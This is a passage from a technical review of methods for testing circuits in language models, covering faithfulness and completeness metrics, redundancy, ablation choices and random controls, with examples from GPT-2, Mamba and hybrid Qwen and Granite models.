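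On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, Haklay and colleagues ranked connections with and without letting their effects at different tokens cancel. The two rankings differed on 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was applied to different samples of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in the five models it examines, cancellation removes 7% to 13% of the total size of the connections' effects when the signed effects are added up over all positions.

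A circuit can be faithful without showing when a recurrent layer contributes to the behaviour. For example, layer 39 of Mamba-370m takes in names early in the prompt and supplies the answer at the last token. A circuit with one node for the whole layer keeps it intact at every token, so it can't distinguish these two steps. A circuit with one node per token can, but the state at one token contains much of the state at the previous one.

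Suppose the circuit includes a layer's state at token 10 but not at token 5. In the one-number example with a decay of 0.9, zeroing the state after token 5 leaves 4.10 at token 10 instead of 6.51. Letting the model recompute the later state changes a node that is supposed to stay intact, but restoring that state to 6.51 brings back everything the ablation removed. Writes and layer outputs are better nodes because each belongs to a single token, although a changed write still alters all later states.

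Haklay and colleagues also treat each link between two tokens in an attention head as a separate connection. The counterpart in Mamba is the term that one earlier token contributes to a later token's readout. The knockout experiments showed that information can still pass through the short convolution when such a term is removed, so a per-token circuit is harder to isolate in Mamba than in a transformer.

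### The floor and the distance from the ablation

The score with everything ablated (the floor) depends on how the recurrent state is ablated. Suppose the logit difference equals a one-number state, which is 4 after "Lucas" and −4 after "Martha". On the "Lucas" prompt, holding the state at zero gives a floor of 0. Resetting it once, before the name appears, gives a floor of 4 because the layer still writes the name to the state afterwards. The ratio is then undefined because the floor equals the intact score. Replacing the state with its mean over equal numbers of both prompts gives 0, but the mean over a set in which three-quarters of the prompts contain "Lucas" gives 2. Replacing it with the state from the "Martha" prompt gives −4.

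Faithfulness also depends on the position of the scored token. In this example, the intact model scores 10 at every token, the floor is 0, and any error in the state lowers the score by the size of the error. In circuit A, an ablation at token 2 removes 8 from a state with a decay of 0.8. In circuit B, replaced writes remove 0.1 at every token from a state with a decay of 0.99.

| Faithfulness measured at | Circuit A | Circuit B |
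|---|---|---|
| Token 2 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Token 10 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Token 20 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Token 200 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Circuit A scores almost perfectly at token 20 but loses 80% of the behaviour at token 2. Scoring only token 20 is acceptable if the claim is only about the final answer, as on the indirect-object task. If the claim is about predicting text in general, the experimenter has to score every token. Circuit B does well on a short prompt but fails on a long one because its errors build up faster than they fade. Testing it at several prompt lengths would reveal the failure.

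The example is simpler than a real model, in which later layers can amplify or correct an error. Accuracy can also hide damage at the scored token itself, as it did in Zeng and colleagues' dictionary experiment.

### How much the scores depend on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices in any faithfulness test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, which replacement value to use, which tokens to ablate, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

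A later study rescored the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the intact model's logit difference, using mean ablation of whole components at the tokens outside the circuit. Ablating connections instead matches the original hypothesis best, but it gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every token than at specific tokens. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the means.

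The faithfulness percentage also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 1.5 out of 2.25, or 67%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The second method also gave substantially higher figures for the real circuit. Percentages varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands, which can happen when the intact model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

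A small constructed transformer shows why no replacement is correct for every purpose. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resampling from another text leaves it intact, because positions are the same in every text, so the connection can be left out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For the necklace sentence, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model expect a name, and mean ablation if it should only choose between names.

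Likewise, a recurrent head that tracks how much text the model has processed would belong to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling between prompts of the same length.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A score that changes with the method could still rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on circuits of equal size in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They used four tasks in pretrained language models, including the indirect-object task, and ten tasks in smaller models built to contain known circuits.

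They calculated each circuit's faithfulness from the KL divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, always using resampled values outside the circuit, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. On a task about completing years, they counted valid answers instead. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness does worse on this second measure.

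The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs among circuits that four search algorithms found in the pretrained models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging over intermediate steps. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, tests connections one at a time. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep.

| Search algorithm | Faithfulness with resampling | With means | With zeros |
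|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs that are not tied. Faithfulness with resampling misranked considerably fewer, and when it ranked the wrong circuit higher, that circuit did worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. Mistakes under zero ablation can be more serious, averaging 11.75 points for Edge-SP.

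The standard of comparison is itself an ablation score, so the columns for means and zeros partly show how far those replacements disagree with resampling. The resampling column avoids this problem, but it still compares similarity over all next tokens with agreement on the answer, which can reasonably differ. Changing the formula doesn't eliminate misranking. Across the four algorithms, resampled faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference.

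Geng and colleagues attribute much of the misranking to what they call context distortion, in which the circuit's components receive inputs from ablated components and so compute under conditions that never arise in the intact model. To test this, they took 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the intact model's values on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of restorations that corrected the ranking and also did so on new prompts. In 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. Because they tried up to 50 sets per pair, the result shows that values outside the circuits can determine which circuit ranks higher, but not that any restoration would correct the ranking.

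Context distortion could be worse in a recurrent model. If ablated components feed a recurrent layer inside the circuit, the distortion accumulates in the layer's state before the layer produces its final output. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues tested recurrent models.

### The circuit search in Mamba-370m

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso searched automatically for the whole indirect-object circuit in Mamba-370m. In their graph, the embedding (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and each of the 48 layers connect to every later layer and to the output, which makes 1,225 edges.

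Testing each edge separately takes a run of the model per edge, so they used EAP with integrated gradients. This method estimates how much the score would change if an edge were ablated by multiplying the change in the edge's value between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the score. They ran the search once with a single estimate per edge and once with an estimate for each edge at each token. For a 20-token prompt, the second version has 24,500 estimates.

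They then ranked the edges by score and used binary search to find the fewest top-ranked edges that gave at least 85% accuracy when all other edges carried values from the corrupted prompt. The intact model reaches about 96%.

This procedure does not guarantee a minimal circuit. It finds a cut-off at which removing the circuit's lowest-ranked edge takes accuracy below the target, but higher-ranked edges may still be unnecessary. Adding edges can also lower accuracy, so binary search may miss a smaller circuit that meets the target.

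Ensign and Garriga-Alonso further pruned the version of the circuit without token positions. They divided each layer's connections among the convolution's separate inputs, the recurrence and the output gate's side signal, then ran ACDC with a very low threshold of 0.0001. The pruned circuit reached 88% accuracy on held-out prompts, with an average normalised logit difference of 0.84. Accuracy rose above the 85% target, they say, because most of the removed connections had been hurting performance. The pruned circuit also kept the layer 39 convolution inputs that shift names one token forward, consistent with their earlier tests.

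The normalised logit difference is the faithfulness ratio with the corrupted prompt as the floor, except for an absolute value in the denominator:

(D_patched − D_corrupted) / |D_clean − D_corrupted|

where D is the logit difference in each run. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso added the absolute value to deal with prompts that the model gets wrong. Suppose D is −1 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Without the absolute value, a circuit with D = −3 would score 2 and a circuit with D = 3 would score −1, so a search for high scores would favour circuits that are even more wrong. With it, the scores become −2 and 1.

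The correction also makes the score reward correct answers over agreement with the model. On this prompt, a circuit that exactly reproduces the intact model has D = −1 and scores −1 instead of 1. The correction changes the score only on prompts where the clean run favours the right name less than the corrupted run does, which should be rare in a model with 96% accuracy.

The version with token positions produced a circuit with 85.2% accuracy. The researchers' list of its edges includes 184 of the 195 possible edges into layer 39 from the 39 earlier layers at the five names, but only 11 of 585 at the other 15 tokens. The circuit is therefore very selective about tokens but hardly selective about layers, which a search with one score per edge could not have shown.

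The same circuit keeps 13 edges that leave layer 39 at positions before the last token. Cutting all of them lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.8% and the normalised logit difference from 0.877 to 0.873. The researchers suggest that these edges are mostly spurious, or that other parts of the model compensate when the edges are cut. The first explanation fits their finding that replacing the layer's output mattered only at the last token. Either way, an edge's presence in the circuit is weak evidence that the behaviour depends on it.

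The scores show that the selected edges are enough to choose the right name on most prompts of this kind. The 88% is better evidence than the 85%, because the search was set to stop at 85%. The 88% is also well above the floor, since a model with every edge corrupted would answer the corrupted prompt and almost never give the clean answer.

The score of 0.84 is easier to overrate. If D is 3 on clean prompts and −3 on corrupted ones, this score means that D is 2.04 in the circuit, or 68% of its value in the intact model. The ablated connections also still carry information common to both prompts, such as that the next word should be a name, which the circuit may be unable to compute on its own. And an average does not show whether the circuit matches the model on each prompt. To judge whether the search did better than chance, one would also need the scores of random circuits of the same size.

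### Feature circuits in Mamba

Layers are large units, and researchers would like circuits made of features that stand for recognisable concepts. Arora and colleagues come close to this in Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer. On a subject–verb agreement task, about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token, achieved almost perfect faithfulness when all other neuron activations in their layers were set to their means.

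Feature circuits in Mamba have weaker support so far. The blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* studies a four-layer Mamba model trained on simple children's stories, using one transcoder per layer. Transcoders are wide networks trained to imitate a layer with only a few features active at a time. After "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited". If a sentence about eating toast for breakfast comes first, it predicts "hungry", and one feature in layer 1 becomes strongly active.

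Switching this feature on after "I'm so" changed the top prediction to "hungry", and switching it on during story writing produced stories about food. These tests show that the feature can cause the behaviour. Showing that the model relies on it would also require switching it off in the breakfast prompt, and the post reports no such test.

The author then traced the feature back to the word "eat" through a single channel in layer 0. This step is less certain because the calculation treats the convolution as only rescaling each token's signal. In the larger Mamba models that other researchers have examined, the convolution moves information to the next token, so the calculation could credit the wrong word. The author doesn't report a score for how well the traced path works when the rest of the model is ablated.

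Young's dictionary of writes offers a more direct test of single features. The replacement test that Young ran on Gated DeltaNet also worked in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, where the dictionary entry disturbed the output less than deleting the write at 88.1% of positions. For Gated DeltaNet, Young also predicted how adding a small entry to the state would change the logit of a given token later on:

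change in logit ≈ G × (match with the later token's query) × (match with the output token)

where G is the product of the decays in between. The predictions explained 98% of the variation in the measured changes for the typical feature tested. The formula leaves out the delta rule's erasure, so it works best when later keys barely overlap with the entry. It failed in Mamba-2, and the replacement test did no better than chance in a larger Qwen model. These results concern one write at a time. They do not show that a set of such features would reproduce a behaviour with everything else ablated.

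### Guarantees over a range of replacement values

Any ordinary faithfulness test uses a finite number of replacement values, and a circuit that passes might fail with slightly different ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that provably pass for a whole continuous range. They require that

|output of C with the rest set to α − output of M| ≤ δ

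for every α that the rest of the network can produce on inputs from a chosen region, where δ is the largest error they allow. To check this, they join two copies of the network. One copy processes an input from the region and supplies the replacement values, and the other runs the circuit with those values. A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output, then determines whether the error can ever exceed δ.

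On four image datasets, circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation met this standard in 33% to 63% of cases. Circuits found with the verifier always met it and were about the same size. But searching with the verifier took about 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary method.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset. This protects against accidents in the choice of examples but doesn't cover other replacement values.

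Hadad and colleagues tested small vision networks without recurrent layers, and current verifiers cannot handle large language models, recurrent or not. Recurrence would make verification harder because uncertainty builds up in the state. If a verifier can bound each write only to within 0.1 and the decay is 0.99, it can eventually bound the state only to within 10. In Mamba, uncertain inputs also make the decays uncertain, which widens the bounds further.

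For a single Mamba layer with fixed inputs, the product of the decays limits how much any replacement within a given range can change a later state. This guarantee covers only the layer's state, and a guarantee of faithfulness would have to extend through all the layers above to the model's output.

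## Completeness: what the circuit leaves out

A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, so it can't detect parts the circuit leaves out. Completeness tests instead ablate all or part of the circuit and measure what the rest of the model can still do.

### Two definitions

The original definition comes from the paper that traced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, take a subset K of the circuit C, ablate it both in the circuit and in the whole model M, and compare the two scores:

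incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

Here F is the average logit difference, C \ K is the circuit without K, and M \ K is the model without K. If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing K should affect both equally, so the difference between F(C \ K) and F(M \ K) should be small for every K. Their circuit has 26 attention heads and about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so they test a sample.

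A simpler score comes from ablating the whole circuit once. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) measures completeness as the faithfulness of the circuit's complement, and Arora and colleagues use the same idea:

completeness = (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the floor, as before. Despite the name, 0 is the best result. A score of 1 means that the model does just as well without the circuit.

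### Two components that can each do the job

Suppose components A and B both store the name "Lucas". The logit difference is 4 if at least one of them works normally and 0 if neither does. A circuit containing only A scores 4, the same as the intact model, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. But ablating A in the model also leaves a score of 4, because B still works. The simple completeness score is therefore 1, the worst result. The original test also detects the problem, because removing K = {A} from both leaves the circuit with a score of 0 and the model with a score of 4.

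Now suppose that A and B both depend on an earlier component U. The table compares the two cases.

| Model | Circuit | Circuit alone | Circuit ablated | Largest incompleteness for any K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A or B | A, B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| U, then A or B | U, A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| U, then A or B | U, A, B | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the circuit passes the faithfulness test and the simple completeness test even though it lacks B. Ablating U also disables B, which hides the omission. Only the original test, with K = {A}, reveals it. A good result on the simple test shows that the circuit includes something essential, but other parts may still be missing.

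Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the arrangement of A and B an OR gate. In an AND gate, every input is necessary, and in an ADDER gate, the inputs' effects add up. The type of gate determines which searches can find its parts. Most algorithms start from a clean run and ablate components. With an OR gate, ablating A has no effect while B still works, so a search that removes components one by one discards A and then keeps B. Gradient-based estimates can miss both.

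The opposite approach starts from a corrupted run and restores clean activations. Restoring either A or B recovers the answer, so this search finds both, but it can miss parts of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only the first search finds it, to an OR gate if only the second does, and to an ADDER gate if both do. Their analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. In the example with U, this is true of the gate that combines A and B, but the connections from U to A and B affect the output only through that gate.

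Research on Mamba has used both approaches, ablating parts of a clean run by cutting links between tokens and repairing a corrupted run by restoring activations from the "Michael Jordan" prompt. Restoring activations is better suited to finding a fact that several layers store. The search for the indirect-object circuit in Mamba-370m stopped once the selected edges reached 85% accuracy on their own, so it could stop without including a second route to the same answer.

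### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Kevin Wang and colleagues found redundancy while checking their own circuit. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as "backup name movers".

Backup heads are hard to find in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one such head directly contributes 0.07 to the logit difference when the name movers work and 0.21 when they don't. A ranking based on the intact model would put this head far below the main heads.

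Even with the backups included, the circuit failed the hardest completeness test. The incompleteness score was small when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers built K one head at a time to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference of 3.56.

They also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct name. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the intact model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. The smaller circuit was therefore more faithful, but testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applies the original test to a circuit in Llama-7B that tracks which object is where, and suggests backup heads as one reason for the remaining gap.

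A score can survive ablation even when the model has no second route. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that the heads opposing the correct name have less effect once the name movers are ablated. Suppose the main heads contribute 5, the opposing heads −2 and the rest of the model 1, for a total of 4. Ablating the main heads should leave −1, but if the opposing heads' contribution also drops to 0, the score is 1. This looks like partial self-repair, although no component has taken over the task. The paper cites evidence that layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, explains part of the effect.

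Researchers can also remove a circuit and repeat the search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. In all four models, the second search found almost nothing that could do the task. This result makes a compact backup circuit unlikely but, as stated in the paper, does not rule out redundancy spread over many connections.

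### Where a recurrent model can keep a second copy

Every recurrent layer reads the residual stream and writes to its own state. Once "Lucas" enters the stream, dozens of layers can store it independently. Replacing one layer's state leaves the copies in the others, so a small effect doesn't show that the model can work without the information.

The short convolution, which let information bypass the knockouts, also holds the most recent inputs outside the recurrent state. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), for example, adding a four-token convolution to a Gated DeltaNet layer doesn't change the size of its recurrent state. If the relevant word is among the last few tokens, the layer can still use it after an experimenter replaces the whole state.

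Hybrid models also have an attention cache. *Shared KV Caching for Replicated 27B Inference* (2026), which is about reusing processed prompts, lists what a system has to save: the attention keys and values, the convolution's memory and the recurrent state. To remove a word from a hybrid's memory, an experimenter has to deal with all three in every layer that may have stored it.

Heads of the same kind can also duplicate one another, as the state-sink experiments on Mamba-2 suggest.

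### The Encode–Address study

Zeng and colleagues provide the most detailed example of this problem in hybrid models. Their prompts list eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and ask for the value of one key. Each prompt ends with the start of the answer, so the next token should be the value. They used 100 prompts in each of three formats, mainly with two Qwen3.5 models, which use Gated DeltaNet, and two Granite 4.0 models, which use Mamba-2.

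To find where the lookup happens, they cut Qwen3.5-9B off at successive depths and read out its answer. Accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer, which raised it two-thirds of the way to the full model's level. They call this layer the reader. They then tested the recurrent layers in blocks. Each block is an unbroken run of three recurrent layers, and Qwen3.5-9B has eight of them.

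Removing a block means setting the outputs of its recurrent layers to zero at every token while leaving the feed-forward and attention layers intact. Two blocks stood out:

- Removing the first block reduced accuracy from 100% to 1%, even though every attention layer still worked. Zeng and colleagues call it the Encode block.
- Removing the block just before the reader had the effect already described: accuracy stayed at 100% while the logit difference halved. The reader's attention to the right entry also fell from 0.83 to 0.06. They call this the Address block.

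The Address block looks unnecessary when judged by accuracy alone, but necessary when judged by transplants. The researchers copied the block's output, as described earlier, and also its recurrent states and its input. Every transplant went from a donor prompt into a host prompt with the same dictionary but a different question.

| Intervention on the Address block in Qwen3.5-9B | Result |
|---|---|
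| Set its output to zero at every token | 100% of answers still correct |
| Copy in the donor's output at the final token | 99% answer the donor's question |
| Copy in the donor's recurrent states just before the final token | 99% answer the donor's question |
| Copy in the donor's input at the final token | 0% answer the donor's question |

The last two rows show that the block's three recurrent states already specify which key to look up by the second-last token, and that the input at the final token does not determine the answer. Copying the states of the Encode block or of the block just before the Address block did not redirect any answers either.

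The reader finds an entry by comparing a query from the final token with the keys of earlier tokens. To see which of these the Address block affects, Zeng and colleagues computed either the query or the keys without the block and computed the other normally. The right entry received the most attention in every prompt when they altered the keys, but in only about half the prompts when they altered the query. The recurrent layers therefore supply the query that attention uses to find the entry in the dictionary.

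The researchers replaced the Encode block with a fitted linear map that processes each token separately. Accuracy on the dictionary task stayed at 100%, although perplexity (the exponential of the prediction loss) on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. The task therefore needs this block to pass on each token's identity but not to move information between tokens, which removing the block alone could not have shown.

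### What the Encode–Address circuit leaves out

The circuit consists of the Encode block, the Address block and the reader. It is incomplete in Qwen3.5-9B, because the model still answers correctly without the Address block. Zeng and colleagues explain that later recurrent blocks carry a weaker signal about the requested key. The Address block's stronger signal prevails when it is present, but without it the weaker signal is enough for later attention layers to find the value.

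The role of the later layers was confirmed by cutting the model off just after the reader. Accuracy in this shortened model was 75%, and removing the Address block lowered it to 35%. The block matters much more when the later layers cannot compensate for its loss.

The simple completeness score would not detect this, because ablating the whole circuit includes ablating the Encode block, which by itself reduces accuracy to 1%. The circuit would therefore appear almost perfectly complete, like U and A in the earlier example. The original test, with K as the Address block alone, should reveal the gap. Without that block, the full model keeps its accuracy, but the circuit would have to rely on a reader that hardly attends to the right entry.

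There is also redundancy among the three blocks that feed information into the Address block from below. The Address block's output could still redirect the answer when the researchers computed it with any one of the three removed, but not with all three removed. Testing them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

The convolution may be another source of redundancy. The prompts end with a phrase such as "The value of mango is" and a formatting marker, so the key is two tokens before the final one. A four-token convolution can therefore carry it directly to the final token in any recurrent layer. The experiments don't show whether the backup signal comes from the convolution.

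### Single layers and whole blocks

Testing one layer at a time would have missed most of the circuit. The table compares the effect of intervening on the whole Address block with the largest effect from any single layer in it.

| Model | Answers redirected: whole block | Answers redirected: best single layer | Accuracy after removal: whole block | Accuracy after removal: most damaging layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
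| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99% | 0% | 13% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 100% | 93% | 0% | 73% |

In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each of the three layers seems nearly dispensable on its own, but together they are essential. In the Granite model, one layer accounts for most of the transplant's effect, so the need to test whole blocks varies between models. The gate-patching results in *Beyond State Capacity* are similar to the Qwen results, with gains that grew as more layers were included.

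Even a whole block can be too small a unit to transplant. Granite 4.0 7B has two readers, each with its own Address block. Transplanting the first block moved the first reader's attention to the donor's entry but changed only 3% to 6% of answers, because the second reader still used the host's question. Transplanting both blocks redirected 90% to 100% of answers, depending on the prompt format.

Zeng and colleagues also swapped Address blocks between models, using fitted linear maps to translate the activations. Granite 4.0 1B reached 92% accuracy with the block from Qwen3.5-0.8B, compared with 1% when its own block was removed and not replaced. Setting the inserted block's recurrent outputs to zero reduced accuracy to 28%. The recovery therefore depends on the block's recurrent computation, not just its feed-forward layers.

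### Six model sizes

The researchers repeated the tests in six Qwen3.5 models. The figures below match the averages over the three prompt formats wherever separate results are available. For Qwen3.5-9B, the 92% is the average of 100% on each of two formats and 76% on the third, which puts each value before its key.

| Model | Recurrent / attention layers | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
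|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 18 / 6 | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 18 / 6 | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 24 / 8 | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 24 / 8 | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 48 / 16 | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 30 / 10 | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In the four smaller models, one Address block guides all the readers, because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different readers, and no single block can redirect the answer.

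The two tests give very different results in the 27-billion-parameter model. Transplanting five blocks together redirects 98% of answers, but removing the same five blocks has no effect on accuracy. In a transplant, the donor's signal competes with signals from the host's other components, so a redirected answer shows that the donor's signal overrode them. Removal introduces no competing signal, so it tests whether the rest of the model can maintain its accuracy without those blocks, and in this case it can.

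Redundancy does not simply increase with size. The last model, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, depends heavily on its Address blocks. The comparison includes only one such model, so it cannot show whether the model's design or something about its training is responsible.

### Does retrieval belong to attention alone?

Michalak and Abreu (2025) concluded in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* that the recurrent layers of hybrid models play no part in retrieval. They tested AI21 Labs' Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of Google's RecurrentGemma. In prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, they hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park among unrelated essays and asked the models to find it.

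They then set attention heads to zero, starting with those whose attention was most spread out. In the main version, they let the model read the prompt normally and set the heads to zero only while it generated its answer. With no attention heads left, all three models scored 0%. Repeating the text and the question, a technique that can help recurrent models remember, did not restore retrieval. In Jamba, keeping about 15% of the heads was enough for nearly perfect results.

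These results show that the recurrent layers cannot replace attention on this task. The models had built their recurrent states with attention working normally, but still could not recover the sentence from them. General damage probably doesn't fully explain this failure, since Jamba without attention lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks. But it lost about 42 points on MMLU, a harder exam, so the ablation affected more than finding hidden sentences.

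Michalak and Abreu conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but their experiments can't establish this because they never ablated those layers. If retrieval needs both a recurrent layer to specify the target and an attention layer to find it, the two form an AND gate, and removing attention reduces accuracy to zero however much the recurrent layers contribute.

Zeng and colleagues ran the missing test in other hybrids. In all four models they examined most closely, removing the first recurrent block while leaving attention intact reduced accuracy to 1% or less. The two studies' measurements are therefore compatible, but the claim that recurrent layers contribute nothing does not hold for hybrids in general. It could still be true of RecurrentGemma or Jamba, which Zeng and colleagues did not test.

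A third experiment, reported in *DASC* (2026), used a similar hidden-item test on Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, two hybrids with Gated DeltaNet-style layers. Zeroing the stored attention keys and values reduced accuracy to 0%, while zeroing the stored recurrent states changed it by at most one percentage point. This seems to favour the attention-only view, but according to the paper it does not show that the recurrent states are redundant in general.

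The timing probably explains the difference. *DASC* clears the states after the model has processed a shared opening text, and the recurrent layers then process the rest of the prompt. If the question comes in that later part, the recurrent layers can still store which item it asks for. Zeng and colleagues replaced the states after the model had read the question. Together, the results suggest that attention holds the text to be searched and the recurrent state holds what to search for. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that long-range recall depends "disproportionately" on attention layers, a weaker claim that fits all these results.

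### Necessity and sufficiency in Mamba

For a purely recurrent model, the closest counterparts to these tests are the necessity and sufficiency scores in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. The best groups of activation dimensions scored 0.72 and 0.58.

Necessity is based on how much performance falls when the researchers set a group's activations to zero, and sufficiency on how much the output probabilities change when they copy those activations in from another input. The description omits how they scaled these changes, so a necessity of 0.72 cannot be read as a 72% loss in performance.

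Sufficiency in this sense also differs from faithfulness, because the rest of the model continues to work normally, as in a transplant. So a score of 0.58 doesn't show that the dimensions alone would reproduce 58% of the behaviour. If several groups work together, as the paper suggests, any one group would also be an incomplete circuit.

Whether a component is necessary depends on how performance is measured. In the same paper, removing layer 20 of a 24-layer Mamba model raised next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 77.0%, while removing layer 19 or 21 lowered it to about 33%. But removing layer 20 also changed the model's output far more than removing either neighbour did (a KL divergence of 813, against 1.0), so layer 20 is the most important of the three for preserving that output.

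## Control comparisons and circuits that are not unique

Removing almost any large part of a language model makes it worse, so a drop in performance after an ablation proves little by itself. The drop supports a circuit claim only if a comparable ablation elsewhere in the model does less harm. Researchers have matched these control ablations to the circuit by number of components, component type and activity, and each kind of matching guards against a different error. Even if a circuit passes these comparisons, a different circuit may pass them too.

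### Random controls in a hybrid model

A size-matched random control applies the same ablation to an equal number of randomly chosen components. It helps distinguish the loss of a particular function from general damage. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* uses this control on Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers. The researchers compared removing every layer of one kind with removing the same number of randomly chosen layers, measuring accuracy on five benchmarks and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

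| Layers removed | Mean accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 7.6 |
| All 18 recurrent layers | 20.2% | 268,337 |
| 18 random layers | 19.9% | 1,748,920 |
| All 6 attention layers | 21.0% | 625 |
| 6 random layers | 20.6% | 41,154 |

Accuracy can't separate the conditions because every ablated model does about as well as guessing. Guessing earns roughly 25% on each of the four multiple-choice benchmarks and 0% on the fifth, a set of mathematics problems, for an average of about 20%. The scores of 20.2% and 19.9% therefore show that both ablations broke the model, but not whether recurrent layers matter more than others.

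Perplexity keeps rising after accuracy has reached its floor, but very high values are also hard to interpret. A perplexity of 1.7 million is far worse than giving every token the same probability, so the gap between the two 18-layer conditions is between two models that both fail at predicting text.

In the 6-layer comparison, removing random layers gave a mean perplexity 66 times that of removing the attention layers. Almost all of this gap comes from one of the five random draws, which included layer 0, the first recurrent layer, and produced a perplexity of 204,370. The other four draws averaged 350, lower than the 625 for removing attention, so excluding the draw with layer 0 reverses the conclusion.

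A random draw of 6 layers out of 24 includes layer 0 a quarter of the time, so there was a 24% chance that all five draws would miss it. Removing all the recurrent layers removes layer 0, while removing all the attention layers leaves it in place. The random sets therefore match the targeted ones in size, but they don't control for whether this critical layer is removed.

Position also matters in Falcon-H1. Disabling the recurrent paths in the first third of its blocks lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 25.5%, while disabling those in the last third lowered it only to 53.8%. A better control would draw layers from the same depths as the circuit and use many more random sets. It would also report each result, because a mean can hide an extreme value. By chance, an ordinary set would have a larger effect than all of five random sets one time in six, and than all of 100 random sets about one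 time in a hundred.

### Controls that are too easy to beat

A random control can also be so weak that any plausible circuit beats it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracts 75 circuits from five Pythia transformers and compares each with 100 random sets of the same number of edges. Every circuit outperforms all 100 of its random sets, but the edges in those sets did not have to connect to one another. In the largest model, the circuits keep about 2.8% of the edges, so a random set of that size has about a 1 in 45,000 chance of containing any given three-edge path. Most random sets probably can't carry the relevant information from the input to the output.

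*MechRL*, which trains a program to prune edges from GPT-2 Small, reports a similar comparison, in which random subgraphs scored 0.00 on all seven behaviours left out of the program's training. Such results show that having the same number of edges is not enough, but a connected random subgraph would be a harder test.

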